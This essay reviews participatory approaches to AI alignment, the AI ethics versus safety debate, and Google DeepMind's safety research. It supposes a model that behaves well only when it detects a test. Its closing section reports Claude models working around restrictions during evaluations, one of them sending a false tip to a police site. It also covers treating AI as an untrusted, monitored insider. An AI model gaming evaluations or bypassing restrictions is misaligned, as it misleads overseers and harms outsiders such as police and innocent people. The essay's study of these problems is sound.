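The team first asked hate speech experts which themes mattered to each community. They then used one language model to elicit questionable answers on those themes from another, and picked out ambiguous conversations. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 Americans discussed these conversations in eight focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

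In one example, a would-be student from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships. The chatbot replies that five years of work in industry mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge and referred the user to someone who could.

The researchers compared the result with rules that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules by theme and counted some under more than one.

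| Share of each ruleset | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Being helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

The comparison shows that participants noticed faults, such as false certainty and unfounded assumptions about the user, to which the developers had given less space. It does not show that ordinary people care less about harm than developers do. The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations to spare the participants, and people who saw only borderline cases had less reason to ask for rules against blatant abuse. Participants also never brought up existential risk, which only Anthropic among the developers mentioned in its rules, but nobody had shown them a conversation that would raise it.

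Bergman and colleagues say the process was not "fully participatory". Participants did not use the chatbot themselves, propose the rules or control the study, although the first group from each community could suggest missing themes for the second. By Mohamed's definition, STELA is therefore somewhere between rating and participation. The study also did not test whether a chatbot trained on the rules would do less harm.

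### Later work on public input

Others have continued this line of research. *CALMA* (2025), which cites STELA, proposes a process for deriving the criteria for aligning a model from the context of its use. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) collects 281 papers on the subject from a large archive of language research. To make approaches comparable, it describes each one by the behaviour sought, the norm invoked, how that norm is modelled and tested, and the theory used to justify the choice. This would help here, since STELA's focus groups and a large opinion poll could both be presented as representing the public.

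*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes projects that use public deliberation to help write a model's constitution, the document of principles that developers train it to follow. It says these projects are the clearest existing way for public deliberation to influence a model's behaviour, and that they give a constitution legitimacy by presenting it as the judgement of a wider community than a small engineering team.

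Birhane and colleagues would probably disagree with that last step. They argue that activities organized by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics, in which citizens have rights and decision-makers answer to them. A company that invites the public to comment on a constitution can usually ignore the comments. Public input may improve the document without giving the company any authority to impose it.

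### Objections to participation

The same difference in power creates a risk of co-optation, where an organisation uses participants to serve its own ends. Birhane and colleagues trace the problem to the British Empire, which governed parts of Africa through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. They worry that companies could profit from Masakhane's freely shared data while its speakers gain little. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, the philosopher Warmhold Mollema warns that "participation" could become a new term for ethics washing. He is also wary of "reverse tutelage", a proposal in *Decolonial AI* that people on the periphery should teach those at the centre, because it can cast the rich world as generously allowing others to take part. He still keeps the idea because the people affected know the harmful consequences from experience.

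Co-optation is a reason to give participants ownership or a veto, as the Māori speakers had, rather than to leave them out. Mohamed says little about such powers in his keynotes. *Power to the People?* goes further and lists questions for organisers, including what participants will own and whether they can challenge the product's existence.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to consultation than it first appears. STELA's participants received $150 each, $6,600 in total, not counting the cost of the experts, the moderator and the researchers' time. Collective exploration costs far more because it is slow, and its benefits, such as trust and shared knowledge, are hard to measure. The cost also grows with the number of communities. Bergman and colleagues do not know how many groups would be enough, or whether developers should tune a separate model for each place.

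Including more groups also brings more disagreement. Mohamed asks researchers to be comfortable with it, but a chatbot still has to give some answer. *Positive Alignment* describes one technical option, which is to connect a general model to several smaller ones that each represent a community, so that developers can add a perspective without retraining the whole system. This preserves differences in outlook but cannot settle a conflict over whether the chatbot should answer at all. Bergman and colleagues accept that communities may want rules that conflict with human rights, and that deferring to experts may be necessary in those cases. People other than the participants would then be deciding whose values count, which is the problem participation was supposed to solve.

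Some dangers are also invisible to participants. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test and badly otherwise, a focus group reading its test conversations would see only the good behaviour. Finding the fault would take technical work, such as examining the model's internal computations, and being affected by the system would give people no advantage in doing that work. None of the studies above looked for this kind of danger.

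Mohamed comes close to the issue at Stanford when he discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change only before anyone knows its effects. He offers participation as a way out, because people can keep revising a system as they learn. That works for a biased filter or an unhelpful writing tool, whose faults show up in use and can be corrected, but not if the first visible failure is irreversible. People outside the laboratory could still help decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company must produce before release, but they would depend on technical researchers to tell them how large the risk is.

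## Where Mohamed stands between AI ethics and AI safety

Mohamed's approach allows for technical work on dangers the public cannot see, but he does not seem to have said how much effort such work deserves. Other researchers have taken clearer positions. Some think talk of extreme risk distracts from present harm, some think severe risks need dedicated technical work, and others think technical safety research goes wrong without social research. Mohamed seems closest to the last view, but this is an interpretation, because he has not said where he stands in the debate.

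### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. The four promptly objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. They attributed AI's harms to the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They did agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

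Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, argue the point more fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software as harms AI causes, and accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscience to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she accused AI companies of making unsubstantiated claims of power while environmental damage and labour exploitation went unnoticed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

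If extreme risk is real, some loss of attention to other problems might be worth accepting. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, outlines the case that it is real. Machines could surpass people in the abilities needed to take control, possibly fairly soon, and an unaligned AI may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, admits that the argument is uncertain. Hanna and Bender's dismissal of it relies partly on their belief that language models cannot reason, which is less plausible now than when they wrote.

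Whether attention to one field comes at the other's expense is an empirical question. Let A be attention to AI safety, B attention to AI ethics, and T the total. Then:

ΔB = ΔT − ΔA

If total attention is fixed, ethics loses whatever attention safety gains. But warnings about extinction might make people care more about AI's effects in general, and ethics would gain if total attention grew by more than attention to safety did. Häggström cites two early tests. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the safety warnings of spring 2023, though many other things changed that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people became more supportive of work on ethics problems after reading about AI safety.

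Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated outcomes by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

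The table gives the estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
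| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The distraction claim predicts a fall like the 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce that fall. Its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. Participants in June also thought, in general, that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

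These experiments measure opinions after people have read a few headlines. Participants can rate every harm highly, without having to choose between them as a regulator with ten staff must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at some of those wider effects and found little evidence that talk of extinction causes them. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The argument still seems sound, though it shows only that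 the critics have not proved their case.

Mohamed objects to who sets the agenda in earlier safety efforts. *Decolonial AI* criticized the Asilomar principles over a small group's priorities, and no survey of the public could confirm or refute that criticism.

### Starting from accidents or from extinction

Researchers starting from very different points have concluded that social and technical safety belong together. Raji and Dobbe (2024) began with accidents. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compares each of three problems from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases.

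In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber had a form of backup for inattentive operators, because managers could review how operators behaved, but they rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", whereas a technical researcher might see a missing backup.

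Their medical case concerns a Texas cancer centre that spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson. Privacy law barred the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals. When a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but those four cases did not change Watson's recommendations.

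Raji and Dobbe conclude that reports of such failures hardly ever attribute them to a technical malfunction. Their cases support a weaker claim. Uber's managers neglected their duties, but better detection software might still have saved the pedestrian. The case does show that an available safety measure can fail because nobody uses it, which testing the software would not reveal. Raji and Dobbe therefore want affected communities to help set safety requirements and to have meaningful ways to dissent. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks.

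The machine learning researcher David Krueger starts from the possibility of human extinction. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. The developer gets all the money and bears almost none of the risk, so it has an incentive to release the system. Economists call such harm to others an externality and usually propose rules or taxes to correct it.

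Krueger also doubts that alignment would be enough. If AI systems obeyed their developers, a few companies could become extremely powerful. If they obeyed their users, everyone could exploit weaknesses in laws and institutions that people aren't now clever enough to find. Partial alignment could even raise the danger, since companies could profitably sell a system that works most of the time, but not one that nobody can control. He thinks that technical researchers should do much more to support governance, and that the AI ethics community has relevant expertise that his own community barely understands.

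### The position nearest to Mohamed's

Mohamed shares Gebru and Bender's concern with who holds power over AI, but his texts do not suggest that he shares their views on extreme risk. He and his co-authors called the safety of artificial general intelligence a critical issue and asked for more technical research on alignment. In his keynote, he said that safety work is incomplete without the people it protects, which implies that he considers the work worth completing.

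His use of colonial history does not make him an opponent of safety research either. According to Häggström, the philosopher Émile Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and distrusts safety researchers because they share intellectual roots with people who want to build it quickly. Mohamed and his co-authors instead ask researchers to learn from colonial history while continuing to build AI, and Mohamed works for a company that is trying to develop AGI.

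Mohamed's position is probably closest to Raji and Dobbe's. Like them, he starts from systems already in use, thinks the designer's intent is too narrow a standard, and wants affected people to be able to object. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a definition that would suit him too, since it rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Krueger reaches some of the same conclusions, but Mohamed has not given extinction as a reason for them. Unlike Krueger, he also does not seem to have proposed that society may need to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

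Some evidence counts against this reading. Mohamed's social research is almost entirely about present harms, and he has said very little about extreme risk, which a reader could take as quiet agreement with Gebru and Bender. But researchers avoid subjects for many reasons, including lack of expertise, and his few explicit statements seem a better guide to his views.

### Safety research at Google DeepMind

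Mohamed's employer, Google DeepMind, has published research based on both the second and the third view. Since 2016 it has had an AGI safety team responsible for technical work against severe harms from AI. The team's head, Rohin Shah, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he does not expect AI systems to develop catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he works on the problem because he finds the arguments plausible enough to justify a large effort.

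Shah thinks putting known safety measures into a product is often the harder task. Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and competence in many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make something else worse, so he wants more people who can get obvious improvements working. He also favours projects that the company will want to use or that need a leading laboratory's models and computing power.

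Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe the company's approach in detail. They argue that society cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, and divide the sources of harm into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
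- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

The paper covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones unlikely. It also leaves out structural risks because these often need individual solutions and new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. It does not dismiss these risks, and it describes technical solutions as "only half of the picture".

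The farmers who lost credit because of accurate forecasts fit the structural category well, because even if one bank had kept lending, the others could still have refused. The American health-care program is harder to place. Its bias counts as a mistake if the buyers wanted to find the sickest patients. If they wanted only to save money, the bias was neither a mistake nor misalignment, and it was not clearly structural either, since a different target would have removed much of it. Shah and colleagues say their categories are not exhaustive, and neither case reaches their threshold of severe harm. Still, Mohamed and his co-authors' main question, whose wishes a system should follow, falls into this gap in the categories, and defining misalignment by the developer's intent does not resolve it.

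Shah and colleagues offer a partial reply, that better methods of aligning models to any chosen target would help governments regulate those models, even where the rules are vague. This resembles the technology-first approach that Gabriel doubts.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of testing. For misinformation, the capability layer measures how often a model produces false statements. The human-interaction layer examines whether people believe them, which may depend on how an application presents the text. The systemic layer looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in news. Its October 2023 survey of existing tests found few at the last two layers, and 75% of all the tests covered only text output.

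The two papers differ less than their titles suggest. Weidinger and colleagues also expect governments and other outsiders to do much of the systemic work, because developers often lack the expertise and the public data. They disagree with a purely technical approach about what counts as proof of safety, because they think harm depends on context and capability tests therefore cannot show that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, think a developer can sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm.

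Both views can be right. A model that cannot help anyone design a pathogen will not do so in any context, so a good capability test can rule that danger out. But the health-care program did harm without any dangerous ability, so a capability test would have missed the problem. Evaluation at the systemic layer is also limited, because many effects appear only after release and evaluators must rely on forecasts until then.

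The two papers have no authors in common, and Mohamed did not co-write either. This may just reflect an ordinary division of labour. William Isaac, Mohamed's co-author on *Decolonial AI*, also co-wrote the evaluation paper, which cites *Decolonial AI* on the need to look beyond technical components. The citation shows that the ideas are connected, but little can be inferred from it about Mohamed's influence on the company.

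Shah also wants more than technical work. He told Wiblin that AI would probably speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up AI development, but that governance might fall behind. If he had to change careers, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices. He also said that Google DeepMind tests its models for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch and won't release a model that does badly enough. But Shah seems comfortable leaving most of the non-technical work to other specialists, whereas Mohamed wants it to shape the technical work itself.

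### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) described one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

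Mohamed does not seem to have commented on the incident, and Weidinger and colleagues wrote three years before it, so applying their ideas to it is an extrapolation.

Technical work could have prevented the tip. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. A test environment that stopped the model from submitting forms to real websites would have blocked this tip and any other. Its designers would not have needed to know about policing. Good monitoring would have found the problem sooner. Researchers could also have trained the model to stop at restrictions and tested whether it did, but that would have been less reliable than blocking the forms.

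Social analysis would have started with the people who might receive what the model sent. At the human-interaction layer, an evaluator could have asked what detectives do with a plausible tip. A more convincing tip that named a real person might have wasted their time or led them to question someone innocent. At the systemic layer, the concern would be that officers might start to ignore genuine witnesses if many companies' models sent such messages. This analysis wasn't necessary to stop the tip, but it would have given Anthropic a reason to treat public websites as a hazard before anything went wrong.

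Cutting off the internet also makes tests less like real use. If a company restores access for realism, it has to decide how much risk outsiders should bear. Raji and Dobbe describe a similar problem with test cars on public roads, where pedestrians bear some of the risk of collecting data. A better test environment would reduce the risk, but it would not settle how soon a company must notify the people its model has affected. The police had a clear interest in that rule, and Mohamed's approach would have let them help write it.
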